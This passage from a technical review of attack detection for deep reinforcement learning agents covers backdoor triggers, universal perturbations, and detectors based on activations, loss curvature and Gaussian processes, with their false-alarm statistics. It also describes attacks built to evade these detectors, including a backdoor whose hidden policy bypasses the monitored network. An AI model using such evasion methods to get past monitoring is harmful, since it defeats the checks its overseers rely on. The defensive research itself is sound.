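A backdoor is another attack that uses the same pattern every time. An attacker who controls an agent's training rewards it for misbehaving whenever a certain trigger appears, and the agent plays normally the rest of the time. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested whether activations reveal triggers that look like part of the game.

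They first used Breakout to show that cleaning the input can fail. A 2022 defence by Bharti and colleagues keeps only the directions in which clean frames vary. It removed a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the screen, which never occurs in clean play, but missed a trigger that looked like a missing brick, because bricks also go missing in ordinary games. A universal perturbation is more like the white square in this respect.

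For the activation study, Vyas and colleagues switched to a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, and the backdoored agent walked into the lava when it saw the trigger. They trained the agent with PPO and recorded the activations of the 256 units in its actor network over 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view. Many units had clearly different activations in the two situations.

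The detector needs no examples of the trigger. It records the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of each unit's activations over 10,000 clean episodes. It then counts the units outside their range and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. By construction, 4% of each unit's clean activations lie outside its range, so with 256 units, about 10 are outside at each step of clean play on average. (The paper gives the number of monitored units as 64 in one place and implies 256 in another.) Unlike HyperNeuron, the method also responds to unusually weak activations.

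With these limits, the detector flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without, for an F1 score of 0.94. That score is consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of the two kinds of episode. The highest area under the ROC curve among the nine versions tested was 0.98.

These are good results for such a simple method, but the clean episodes did not contain the cross of lava, so the detector may have responded to an unfamiliar scene rather than to the backdoor. Showing the same cross to an agent without a backdoor would help to separate the two explanations. Vyas and colleagues trained such an agent but report no detection rates for it.

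The results may also not carry over to universal perturbations. Training taught the backdoored agent to treat the trigger almost like a second goal, which would explain why some of its units responded strongly. An ordinary agent has never learned to recognise a universal perturbation, and the effect may be spread thinly over many units, each of which stays within its normal range. Counting outliers would miss this effect, but a method that considers combinations of activations might detect it.

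### One time step or many

The detectors described so far judge each state separately or, in the grid world, add up simple counts. *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023) shows how much the order and number of steps can matter. It studies hostile opponents, which don't tamper with the victim's input but behave in ways that confuse the victim. In KickAndDefend, a simulated penalty shoot-out, the victim tries to kick a ball past a goalkeeper, and a hostile goalkeeper may win by writhing on the ground.

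Classifiers were trained to tell whether the goalkeeper was hostile or normal, using either the victim's observations (384 numbers) or the activations of 128 units in its network. Given a single time step, the best standard method, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), was right about 71% of the time. An LSTM given whole episodes was right about 98% of the time with either kind of input.

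The comparison changes the type of classifier as well as the amount of data, so the extra time steps may not account for the whole improvement. But even a simple vote across steps can improve accuracy a lot. If each step gave the right answer 71% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote over 35 steps would be right more than 99% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because steps are far from independent.

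For use during play, Caulfield Curley and colleagues averaged the LSTM's last 35 predictions and allowed the detector to remain unsure. The results were:

| Input | Opponent | Correct | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Hostile | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Observations | Normal | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Activations | Hostile | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Normal | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

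Using the activations led to a decision more often against hostile opponents, but it also produced all the wrong decisions. The activations summarised the situation in a third as many numbers and seem to have lost little of the relevant information. Caulfield Curley and colleagues expect them to transfer more easily to other domains.

After an alarm, the victim used the goalkeeper's starting position instead of its current one. This raised the average win rate from 55.3% to 72.1% when the detector used observations and to 72.5% when it used activations. The victim could play without the corrupted information, but an Atari agent under a universal perturbation cannot, because the pattern covers the whole screen.

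This detector learned from labelled examples of hostile play, unlike the detectors from Pintor's and Vyas's groups. The paper doesn't say whether the training data came from the same hostile goalkeepers used in the live test, so the results may not apply to a new kind of opponent.

Other work also suggests using several time steps for detection. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) found that existing detectors missed the anomalies in the test scenarios, while features computed from time series of observations revealed them.

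The simplest way to detect a universal perturbation over time would be to average the activations across successive states. Suppose that the pattern shifts a unit by half a standard deviation in every state. In a single state, this shift would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Over $n$ independent states, the random variation of the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ while the shift stays the same, so after 25 states the shift is 2.5 standard deviations of the average. At 15 decisions a second, 25 states take less than two seconds, compared with the 40 seconds AD3 needs on Pong. The real delay would be longer because neighbouring states in a game are similar. A per-state attack changes its pattern from state to state, so its shifts would be less consistent and would add up less.

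This calculation treats the first layer as linear. Testing it would require only recordings of an agent's activations with and without a fixed pattern.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested an activation-based detector against universal perturbations on a game-playing agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview, lists several related methods. One separates the perturbation from the game's content in a network's compressed representation, and another uses principal component analysis to find attacked inputs in robot path planning.

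The closest recent detector with results on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders is PolicyGuard, which reads states and actions through a network of its own and never looks inside the agent. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, designed it for backdoors. They first record up to 20,000 clean episodes and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions. The uncertainty is low for steps that resemble the recorded ones and high for steps that don't. In the simplest case, with one recorded step at distance $d$ and no noise, it is

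$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly resemblance fades. PolicyGuard raises an alarm when the uncertainty is too high.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but a detector has to work during the game. Guo and Huang therefore join the steps played so far to the remaining steps of many recorded episodes, compute the uncertainty of the current step in each combination, and average the middle half of the results. About 64 recorded episodes were enough.

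The triggers were 3-by-3-pixel patches in a corner of the screen. PolicyGuard's per-step area under the ROC curve was 0.857 on Pong, 0.869 on Breakout and 0.842 on Space Invaders. Against a newer backdoor attack, Q-Inception, it detected 75% of the affected steps on Pong and 80% on Breakout, with a false positive rate of about 10% on both. Detection was much less accurate than for the driver and the grid world, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

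Guo and Huang built agents in which a simple rule switches control to a second, hidden policy when the trigger appears. On these agents, the area under the curve for STRIP, a detector that uses the agent's action probabilities, fell from about 0.90 to 0.48, no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard stayed at 0.86 or above. A detector that reads only the main network's activations could also miss such a backdoor, because the hidden policy bypasses that network. A universal perturbation can't bypass the network, because it works by changing what the network computes.

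PolicyGuard might still have difficulty with universal perturbations. It worked well even when Guo and Huang added random noise of up to 0.2 to the states (they don't give the scale), which suggests that its own network responds little to small changes in pixels. If so, it might detect a fixed pattern of 0.01 only through the agent's unusual actions, as AD3 does.

Newer attacks may also be harder to detect from activations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of layer regression on game agents. This detector relies on perturbations affecting some layers of a network more than others. In 1,000 states perturbed by each attack, it flagged the paper's own attack and another recent one, both of which use generative models, significantly less often than older attacks.

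## Detection from the curvature of the policy's loss

HyperNeuron and similar detectors read the activations for the state the agent receives. A detector can also change that state slightly and measure how much the agent's output changes. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) tests this approach in seven Atari games. At a false positive rate of 1%, the better of its methods detected between 69% and 100% of the attacked states, depending on the game and the attack. All of these attacks computed a new perturbation for each state.

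The method measures a loss that is low when the agent strongly prefers one action and high when it is unsure. The gradient gives an estimate of how much this loss will rise after a small change to the state in a harmful direction. The estimate would be exact if the loss were linear, so a gap between the actual and estimated loss indicates curvature. The loss usually rises less than estimated near a clean state, but this shortfall is smaller or absent near a perturbed one.

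### The loss and the first-order score

The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy and a target distribution $\tau$ over actions:

$$J(s,\tau) = -\sum_a \tau(a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

A detector doesn't know the right action, so it puts all the weight on $a_0$, the action the agent prefers in the state $s_0$ it has received. The loss is then simply $J(s) = -\log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$. A preferred action with probability 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22, and one with probability 0.50 gives 0.69. (For a DQN agent, the probabilities presumably come from a softmax of the action values.)

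The simpler of the two methods, first-order identification of non-robust directions (FO-INRD), adds a little random noise $\eta$ to the state and records the change in the loss:

$$\mathcal{K}(s_0,\eta) = J(s_0+\eta) - J(s_0).$$

The defender records this score over a clean run and calculates its mean and standard deviation. During play, the detector raises an alarm when the score lies more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean. The defender chooses $t$ to give the desired false positive rate.

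If the loss were linear near $s_0$, random noise would raise it as often as lower it, and the average score would be zero for clean and perturbed states alike. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the averages were in fact clearly different, so the linear approximation must leave out something important. A second-order calculation shows what it is. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, then

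$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[\mathcal{K}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature over all pixels, so FO-INRD already responds to curvature, despite its name. But it uses a single random noise sample, which makes the measurement noisy.

### The second-order score

The second method, SO-INRD, subtracts the part of the change that the gradient predicts:

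$$\mathcal{L}(s_0,\eta) = J(s_0+\eta) - \big[J(s_0) + \nabla J(s_0)\cdot\eta\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H\,\eta.$$

The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the detector because the clean run sets the scale. In an invented example, the preferred action has probability 0.80 and the gradient predicts that the nudge will raise the loss from 0.223 to 0.323. If the probability falls to 0.76, the actual loss is 0.274 and the score is −0.049. If it falls to 0.71, the loss is 0.342 and the score is +0.019. With a clean average of −0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.010, the first score is normal and the second is almost seven standard deviations above the average.

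The most informative direction for the nudge would be the one in which the loss curves downwards most sharply. Finding it exactly means analysing the Hessian, which for an Atari state has 28,224², or about 797 million, entries. SO-INRD instead uses the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(s_0))}{\lVert \nabla J(s_0)\rVert_2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a setting of the detector and not the attacker's perturbation bound.

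SO-INRD needs one gradient computation and two runs of the policy per decision. Tekgul and Marchal's FGSM attack, which also needs one gradient, took 0.0013 seconds per state, so SO-INRD should fit easily into the 0.067 seconds between an Atari agent's decisions. Averaging over random directions would take more computation. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024), for example, estimates the curvature of a loss from ten random directions, each of which needs its own gradient computation.

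The division by the gradient's length has a side effect. Substituting $\eta$ into the approximation, with $g = \nabla J(s_0)$, gives

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lVert g\rVert_2^2}\;\mathrm{sign}(g)^{\top} H\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The score thus depends on both the steepness and the curvature of the loss. When the agent is nearly certain of its action, the loss is almost flat and the nudge is large. When the agent rates two actions almost equally, the loss is usually steeper, the nudge is smaller and the score is closer to zero. DeepFool stops at the boundary between two actions, so some of its perturbed states may stand out because the agent is unsure, not because the curvature is different. The published experiments don't separate these two effects.

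### What the theory proves

The theory treats the attack as an optimisation. The attacker wants the agent to take action $b$ and looks for a state near the clean state $\bar s$ that minimises

$$f(s) = -\log \pi(b\mid s) + D(s),$$

where $D$ is a convex measure of the distance from $\bar s$. If the attack succeeds, $b$ is the action the agent prefers in the perturbed state, so the first term is the same loss that the detector measures.

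Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen assume that the perturbed state $s^{\mathrm{adv}}$ is a local minimum of $f$. At a local minimum, $f$ can't curve downwards in any direction. If $D$ curves upwards by at most $c$, the loss can therefore curve downwards by at most $c$:

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J(s^{\mathrm{adv}})\big) \ge -c,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning its most negative curvature.

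The assumption also helps to justify the direction of the nudge. The gradient of $f$ is zero at a minimum, so with $D(s) = \frac{c}{2}\lVert s - \bar s\rVert^2$,

$$\nabla J(s^{\mathrm{adv}}) = c\,(\bar s - s^{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

The gradient points from the perturbed state back to the clean one. The detector can move the state roughly in that direction by taking a small step along the gradient's sign, without knowing the clean state.

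The theorem covers only the perturbed state. For clean states, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen give an argument but no proof. Training adjusts the network's weights over all the states the agent visits, and it does not limit how sharply the loss can curve as the pixels change. They therefore expect stronger downward curvature at clean states. If a clean state had little downward curvature, the theorem would not rule out its having the same score as a perturbed state.

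A further difficulty arises if the network sets negative activations to zero, as the standard Atari network does. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function, which has no derivative where the pieces meet, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes. Within each piece, the action values are linear in the pixels. If a softmax turns them into probabilities, the loss is convex there, so it can't curve downwards. The theorem's inequality then holds inside every piece for both clean and perturbed states, so it can't distinguish them. The negative scores in clean play must come from nudges that cross from one piece to another. The theory can still describe the loss approximately at the scale of the nudge, but the case for the detector rests mainly on the experiments.

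### Six attacks on seven games

The agents played RiverRaid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. The paper calls them DDQN agents, which normally means double DQN, but cites the paper that introduced duelling networks, another variant of DQN. The attacks were FGSM, two iterative versions of FGSM with momentum (MI-FGSM and Nesterov), DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and elastic net. The main text doesn't give the perturbation bounds or the number of states tested, so the results can't be compared with Tekgul and Marchal's at the same bounds.

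The baseline is a detector for image classifiers. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also add noise to the input, but they measure how far the scores drift from the chosen label $y$ towards each other label $z$. If $f_y$ and $f_z$ are the network's outputs before the softmax, the drift is

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big].$$

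The detector adds noise to the image many times, averages the resulting drift in the scores towards each label, rescales the average using clean images and raises an alarm if the drift towards any label is too large. Roth and his colleagues reasoned that common attacks fit their perturbations too closely to one image, so noise partly undoes the attack and shifts the scores back towards the true label. On ImageNet photographs, the test detected at least 99.6% of images perturbed by PGD with a bound of 2/255, at false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

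The table gives SO-INRD's true positive rates per state at a false positive rate of 0.01:

| Game | FGSM | MI-FGSM | Nesterov | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.914 | 0.910 | 0.777 |
| RoadRunner | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.943 |
| Alien | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.945 | 0.875 |
| Seaquest | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.952 | 0.860 | 0.723 | 0.687 |
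| Boxing | 0.994 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.856 | 0.770 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.736 |
| Robotank | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.954 | 0.900 | 0.713 | 0.815 |

Averaged over the seven games, the three detectors compare as follows:

| Attack | SO-INRD | FO-INRD | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.998 | 0.771 | 0.619 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.983 | 0.815 | 0.685 |
| Nesterov | 0.964 | 0.805 | 0.712 |
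| DeepFool | 0.929 | 0.770 | 0.435 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.855 | 0.549 | 0.036 |
| Elastic net | 0.800 | 0.503 | 0.101 |

SO-INRD had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations. FO-INRD was slightly better in the other two, the Nesterov attack on Alien and on Seaquest. At 15 decisions a second, a false positive rate of 1% means a false alarm about every seven seconds of clean play.

The ROC curves for RoadRunner and Robotank show how the detectors compare at different thresholds. On RoadRunner, SO-INRD detects 94–100% of attacked states at a false positive rate of 1%, so a looser threshold can add little. At the same rate, FO-INRD detects 45–86% and the baseline 12–77%. On Robotank, the baseline overtakes FO-INRD against FGSM, both momentum attacks and DeepFool, and comes close to SO-INRD once the defender accepts many false alarms. Against Carlini–Wagner and elastic net, SO-INRD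 stays far ahead over a wide range of thresholds.

The theory doesn't predict which attacks are easiest to detect. SO-INRD missed about 14% of the states perturbed by Carlini–Wagner, even though that attack minimises almost exactly the kind of objective the theorem assumes. It caught nearly all of the states perturbed by FGSM, which takes a single step and generally doesn't end at a minimum. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that attacks with a distance limit, such as FGSM, implicitly solve a similar problem. That may be why SO-INRD detects them at all, but it doesn't explain why it detects FGSM better than Carlini–Wagner. The size of the perturbation is a more likely reason, since FGSM changes every pixel by the full bound, while Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that succeeds.

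The choice of baseline also makes SO-INRD's lead hard to interpret. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't compare SO-INRD with visual foresight or AD3. They call their method the first to detect adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning, although Lin and colleagues had published visual foresight in 2017. They also report only detection rates, so the experiments don't show whether an alarm would help the agent keep its score.

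### Attackers who know the detector

Roth and colleagues tested the baseline against an attacker who knew about the defence, and it still detected 71–81% of the perturbed images, at false positive rates of 2.8–4.5%. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke it with a different attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats their diagnosis that a test built for certain adversarial examples may not work for all of them.

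Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried the approach of Tramèr's group on six of their games. It pushed the baseline's true positive rate below 2%, while SO-INRD still detected 86–99% of the attacked states. They then designed attacks specifically against their own two methods. The true positive rates, again at a false positive rate of 0.01, were:

| Game | SO-INRD | FO-INRD |
|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 0.650 | 0.346 |
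| RoadRunner | 0.849 | 0.348 |
| Alien | 0.445 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.381 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.710 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.712 | 0.325 |
| Robotank | 0.657 | 0.097 |

SO-INRD's average detection rate fell from 0.855 against the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack to 0.629. Perturbations that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect on the agent's performance, so an attacker who accepted a larger loss of effect might lower the detection rate further.

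This test is more thorough than those most detectors for game-playing agents have had. However, the method's own developers ran it, and the baseline also did reasonably well when its developers tested it, before other researchers defeated it.

### Would it detect a universal perturbation?

None of the reported tests used a universal perturbation, although Korkmaz had shown a year earlier that adversarial directions computed in one state work in many others. It is therefore unknown whether SO-INRD would detect a fixed pattern, and there are reasons to expect either result.

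The detector may work on universal perturbations because it learns only from clean play and raises an alarm whenever the score is unusually high or unusually low, so it doesn't need to know how an attacker made the perturbation. It also worked on attacks that clearly violate the theorem's assumption, such as FGSM, so the fact that universal patterns also violate it doesn't by itself mean the detector would fail.

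Work on image classifiers gives a more specific reason by connecting universal perturbations with curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, found a small set of directions in which the boundaries between labels bend around many different images, so that a short move in one of these directions crosses the boundary. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) explains that the more sharply the boundary bends towards an image in some direction, the smaller the change needed to reach it. Random combinations of the shared directions, computed from only 100 images, fooled a small classifier on nearly 85% of new images. Existing universal patterns also lay along sharply curved directions, although the algorithm that produced them did not measure curvature. If Atari agents have the same geometry, a universal pattern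 moves the state in directions where the curvature is unusual.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested a related idea earlier on per-image perturbations. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, they found that the average curvature of the decision boundary has one sign when measured from a clean image and usually the opposite sign when measured from an image that has just crossed it. A detector based on this difference was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet when DeepFool made the perturbations. Its accuracy fell when they multiplied the same perturbations by 2 and by 5, because the curvature near the boundary is a poor guide to the curvature further away. Universal patterns may cause the same problem, since a fixed pattern has to be strong enough for the most resistant states and so probably carries many others well past the boundary.

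The theorem itself also weakens when one pattern has to serve many states. Suppose that the attacker chooses $v$ to minimise the average loss over $n$ recorded states plus a size penalty $\frac{c}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$. Let $J_i$ be the loss for the action the attacker wants in state $s_i$. The same reasoning as before then gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla J_i(s_i+v) = -c\,v, \qquad \lambda_{\min}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2 J_i(s_i+v)\Big) \ge -c.$$

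Both statements are about averages. In some direction, one state could have a curvature of $-9c$ and another $+7c$, which average to $-c$, and the first might look like an ordinary clean state. The gradient in a single state also might not point back towards the clean one, so the detector may nudge the state in a less revealing direction. The actual attacks differ even more from this model, since UAP-S and UAP-O add up DeepFool steps and clip the result, and OSFW(U) takes one averaged gradient step.

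The reasoning behind the baseline raises a similar doubt. Roth and colleagues expected to detect perturbations because attacks fit them too closely to one image, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen likewise contrast a local search around one state with training on all states. Fitting one pattern to thousands of states is closer to training. Such a pattern may be less sensitive to small changes than one fitted to a single state, which would make its effect on the score smaller.

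SO-INRD would probably detect some universal perturbations, but its detection rates for FGSM are a poor guide to how many. As with activations, averaging the score over successive states could help if the pattern shifts the score in the same direction in most of them. A simple test would be to add the patterns from UAP-S, UAP-O and CopyCAT to recorded games and compare the scores with those from clean play.

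### Evidence since 2023

No independent replication or published criticism of SO-INRD from 2024 to 2026 has been found. Schott and colleagues list the method in their 2024 survey, alongside visual foresight and a detector that uses a separately trained model, but don't test it. Recent experiments have used other detectors. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests its perturbed states against the detectors layer regression and EPS-AD, the second of which compares how strongly test and natural samples appear to be perturbed. Guo and Huang compare PolicyGuard with several defences against backdoors, none of which measures the curvature of the loss around a state.

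Unfamiliar states may also affect curvature, even without an attack. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the curvature of a classifier's loss to recognise images unlike its training data. This suggests that a new level or an unusual position in a game could trigger false alarms if the clean run used for calibration contained nothing similar. The 1% false positive rate applies only to states like those in that run.

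Schott and colleagues describe detection as a way to skip perturbed observations when the agent doesn't have to act on every one. Skipping doesn't help against a universal perturbation, because the next observation is perturbed too.

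## What the reported error rates mean over a whole game

SO-INRD has a false positive rate of 1%, but it checks every state, so it would raise about 20 false alarms in a clean game of 2,000 decision steps, which lasts a little over two minutes. AD3 would raise at most one, because it classifies the game as a whole, even though its false positive rate on Breakout appears to be much higher. Two or three false alarms in ten clean games would explain its precision of 0.8 with the PPO agent.

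The published tests also differ in how they measure false alarms, how much data they use and which attacks they include:

| Detector | Unit | False alarm measure | Amount of data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight (2017) | Decision step | Precision at each level of recall | Five runs in each of five games | Three per-state attacks |
| AD3 | Whole game | Precision, from 0.2 to 1.0 | Ten games per agent and attack | FGSM, OSFW and three universal attacks |
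| Driver detector of Pintor and colleagues | Decision step | Area under the ROC curve; 10% false positives when stopping the car | 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked states per attack | Three per-state attacks |
| HyperNeuron | Image | 5% false positives | 50,000 test images | Universal perturbations and patches |
| Grid-world detector of Vyas and colleagues | Episode | 3% false positives | 10,000 clean episodes to set its limits | One backdoor trigger |
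| SO-INRD | State | False positives fixed at 1% | One clean run to set the threshold; number of test states not in the main text | Six per-state attacks |
| PolicyGuard | Decision step | About 10% false positives | Up to 20,000 clean episodes to fit its model | Backdoor triggers |

The detector for hostile goalkeepers averages 35 predictions before it decides, so its error rates are per window of play, yet another unit. AD3 is the only detector in the table with published alarm rates for universal perturbations of a game-playing agent. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues also tested visual foresight against such perturbations, but they reported returns and lost games rather than alarm rates.

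Precision can sometimes be converted into a false positive rate. If an attacker perturbs a share $p$ of the steps, a detector with precision $P$ and recall $R$ has the false positive rate

$$F = R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Lin and colleagues attacked half of the steps, so the last factor is about 1. A precision of 0.9 at a recall of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a false positive rate of 10%, or 200 false alarms in 2,000 clean steps, even though it would look good on one of their curves. The true rate would be somewhat lower, because they counted only the attacks that changed the agent's action.

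### Combining verdicts over a window

If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 1% per state, the chance of a clean 2,000-step game without one is $0.99^{2000}$, about two in a billion. Limiting false alarms to 5% of clean games of this length would require a rate of about 1 in 39,000 states.

A defender can do much better by waiting for several suspicious states. Suppose that the detector flags individual states but raises an alarm only if it has flagged at least 5 of 20 successive states, which cover 1.3 seconds of play. If it flags each clean state independently with probability 0.01, the chance of a false alarm in one window is

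$$\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.4\times 10^{-6}.$$

The rule misses few attacks. If the detector flags 60% of attacked states, again independently, 99.97% of fully attacked windows contain at least five flagged states. Against an attacker who knew about it, SO-INRD detected 63% of attacked states on average, and even its lowest rate, 38% on Seaquest, would catch 93% of these windows. A detector can therefore miss many attacked states and still be useful over a whole game, provided it raises few false alarms.

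The figure of 1.4 in a million depends heavily on states being independent, and Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues themselves point out that sequential Atari states are not. Successive states share three of their four images, and an unusual situation on the screen can last for seconds, so if one clean state looks suspicious, the next probably does too.

In every row of the table, the detector flags 1% of clean states, but the flags come in bursts of different lengths. For simplicity, the game consists of 100 separate windows, and no burst crosses from one into the next.

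| How the false flags occur | False alarm in one window | Clean games with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00014% | 0.014% |
| In bursts of 4 states | 0.1% | 9% |
| In bursts of 5 states | 4% | 98% |
| In bursts of 20 states | 1% | 63% |

With bursts of five, a single burst triggers the alarm, and the rule's error rate is about 29,000 times higher than it would be if errors were independent. Very long bursts are less harmful for a given rate per state, because there are fewer of them. No published test includes burst lengths, so nobody can work out from a rate per state how often a clean game would contain a false alarm. A defender has to measure this by running the complete rule on clean games.

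Missed attacks can cluster as well. A detector that flags every attacked state in 60% of game situations and none in the rest has the same average detection rate as before, but it would miss about 40% of the windows. It could still flag a universal perturbation later in the game, but the agent might have lost points by then.

Instead of counting flags, a detector can add up its anomaly scores. Franzmeyer and colleagues used a standard rule of this kind, called CUSUM (cumulative sum). If $x_t$ is the anomaly score at step $t$ and $k$ is a value slightly above the normal average, a common form of the rule keeps the total

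$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold. A weak but persistent disturbance, such as a universal perturbation, can push the total over the threshold even if no single score is remarkable. Bursts of high scores in clean play can do the same. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned their rule to a false positive rate of 3%.

### When attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate per game produces mostly false alarms if few games are under attack. If the attacker interferes with a share $q$ of all games, the share of alarms that are correct is

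$$P = \frac{qR}{qR + (1-q)F}.$$

Suppose that one game in 1,000 is under attack and that a detector catches every attack but also raises an alarm in 5% of clean games. In 1,000 games, it raises one correct alarm and about 50 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are correct. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked games, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

In published results, the grid-world detector flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without. Its precision, the share of flagged episodes that have a trigger, would be 97% if the two kinds were equally common, but 3% if only one episode in 1,000 had a trigger.

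At this attack rate, a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per game for half of its alarms to be correct. A second detector could help by checking each alarm. If both had false positive rates of 5% and their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in only 0.25% of clean games, and about 29% of their joint alarms would be correct. In practice, an unusual but clean game might well trigger both.

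Whether a precision of 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews a recording after each one, finding one attack per 50 recordings may be worthwhile. If the agent abandons the game after every alarm, as in the AD3 experiment on Pong, the detector would spoil about 50 clean games for each attack it stopped.

### What ten games can show

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rates. If a detector has a false positive rate $F$ per game, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent clean games is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at the usual 95% confidence level:

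$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 10$, the limit is 26%. A detector that raises a false alarm in a quarter of clean games could therefore raise none in a ten-game test. Likewise, a detector that catches ten attacks out of ten may have a true recall of only 74%.

The evidence for AD3 on Pong is stronger than this, because AD3 used the same settings for all three agents and detected all five attacks on each of them. It missed none of the 150 attacked games, which would put recall above 98% if the games were independent. The paper doesn't give the number of clean games. If there were ten for each agent, 30 games without a false alarm would still be consistent with a false positive rate of 9.5%.

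These limits are probably too favourable. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues note that episodes of the same Atari game do not differ much, so ten games may contain less information than ten independent trials. The tests also used only one trained agent for each method, and more games with the same agent can't show how AD3 would work with another.

AD3's precision of 0.7 for the DQN agent on Breakout suggests about four false alarms, if the test included ten clean games. Four false alarms in ten games give an exact 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the false positive rate. The test is therefore too small to tell whether AD3 is a mediocre detector for this agent or a nearly useless one. It also gives only weak evidence that AD3 works better for the A2C agent, where its perfect precision is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26%.

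### Setting the threshold

A threshold chosen because it gave the best results on certain games will usually do worse on new ones. Suppose a detector has 20 settings, each with a 20% chance of raising a false alarm in a clean game. Each setting has an 11% chance of raising no false alarms in ten clean games. If the settings' results were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one setting raised no false alarms. Settings tested on the same games tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

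AD3's scores may have benefited in this way, since the paper doesn't mention using separate games for tuning and scoring. The risk is greater on Breakout and Freeway, where the settings differ between agents, than on Pong, where the same settings worked for all three agents.

Reusing data can also cause errors without any search. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a detector for image classifiers that models the activations for each category separately. The detector appeared to withstand an attack when its threshold was set on the same images used to fit its model, but its true false positive rate was 77%, not the 5% the comparison called for. The model had fit the details of those images, so new clean images were scored as abnormal. This problem is worst when a detector estimates many quantities from few samples. The driver detector, for example, read 512 activations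 and learned from 500 clean states, so a threshold based on those same states would have been unreliable.

SO-INRD fits only the average and standard deviation of one score, but its threshold still depends on the clean run. If that run contained 2,000 states, the 1% rate would depend on the 20 most extreme ones. If those came in bursts of five, they would amount to only four separate events, and the rate in the next game could easily be 0.5% or 2%. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't report how much the rate varied between clean runs.

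### Attackers who know about the detector

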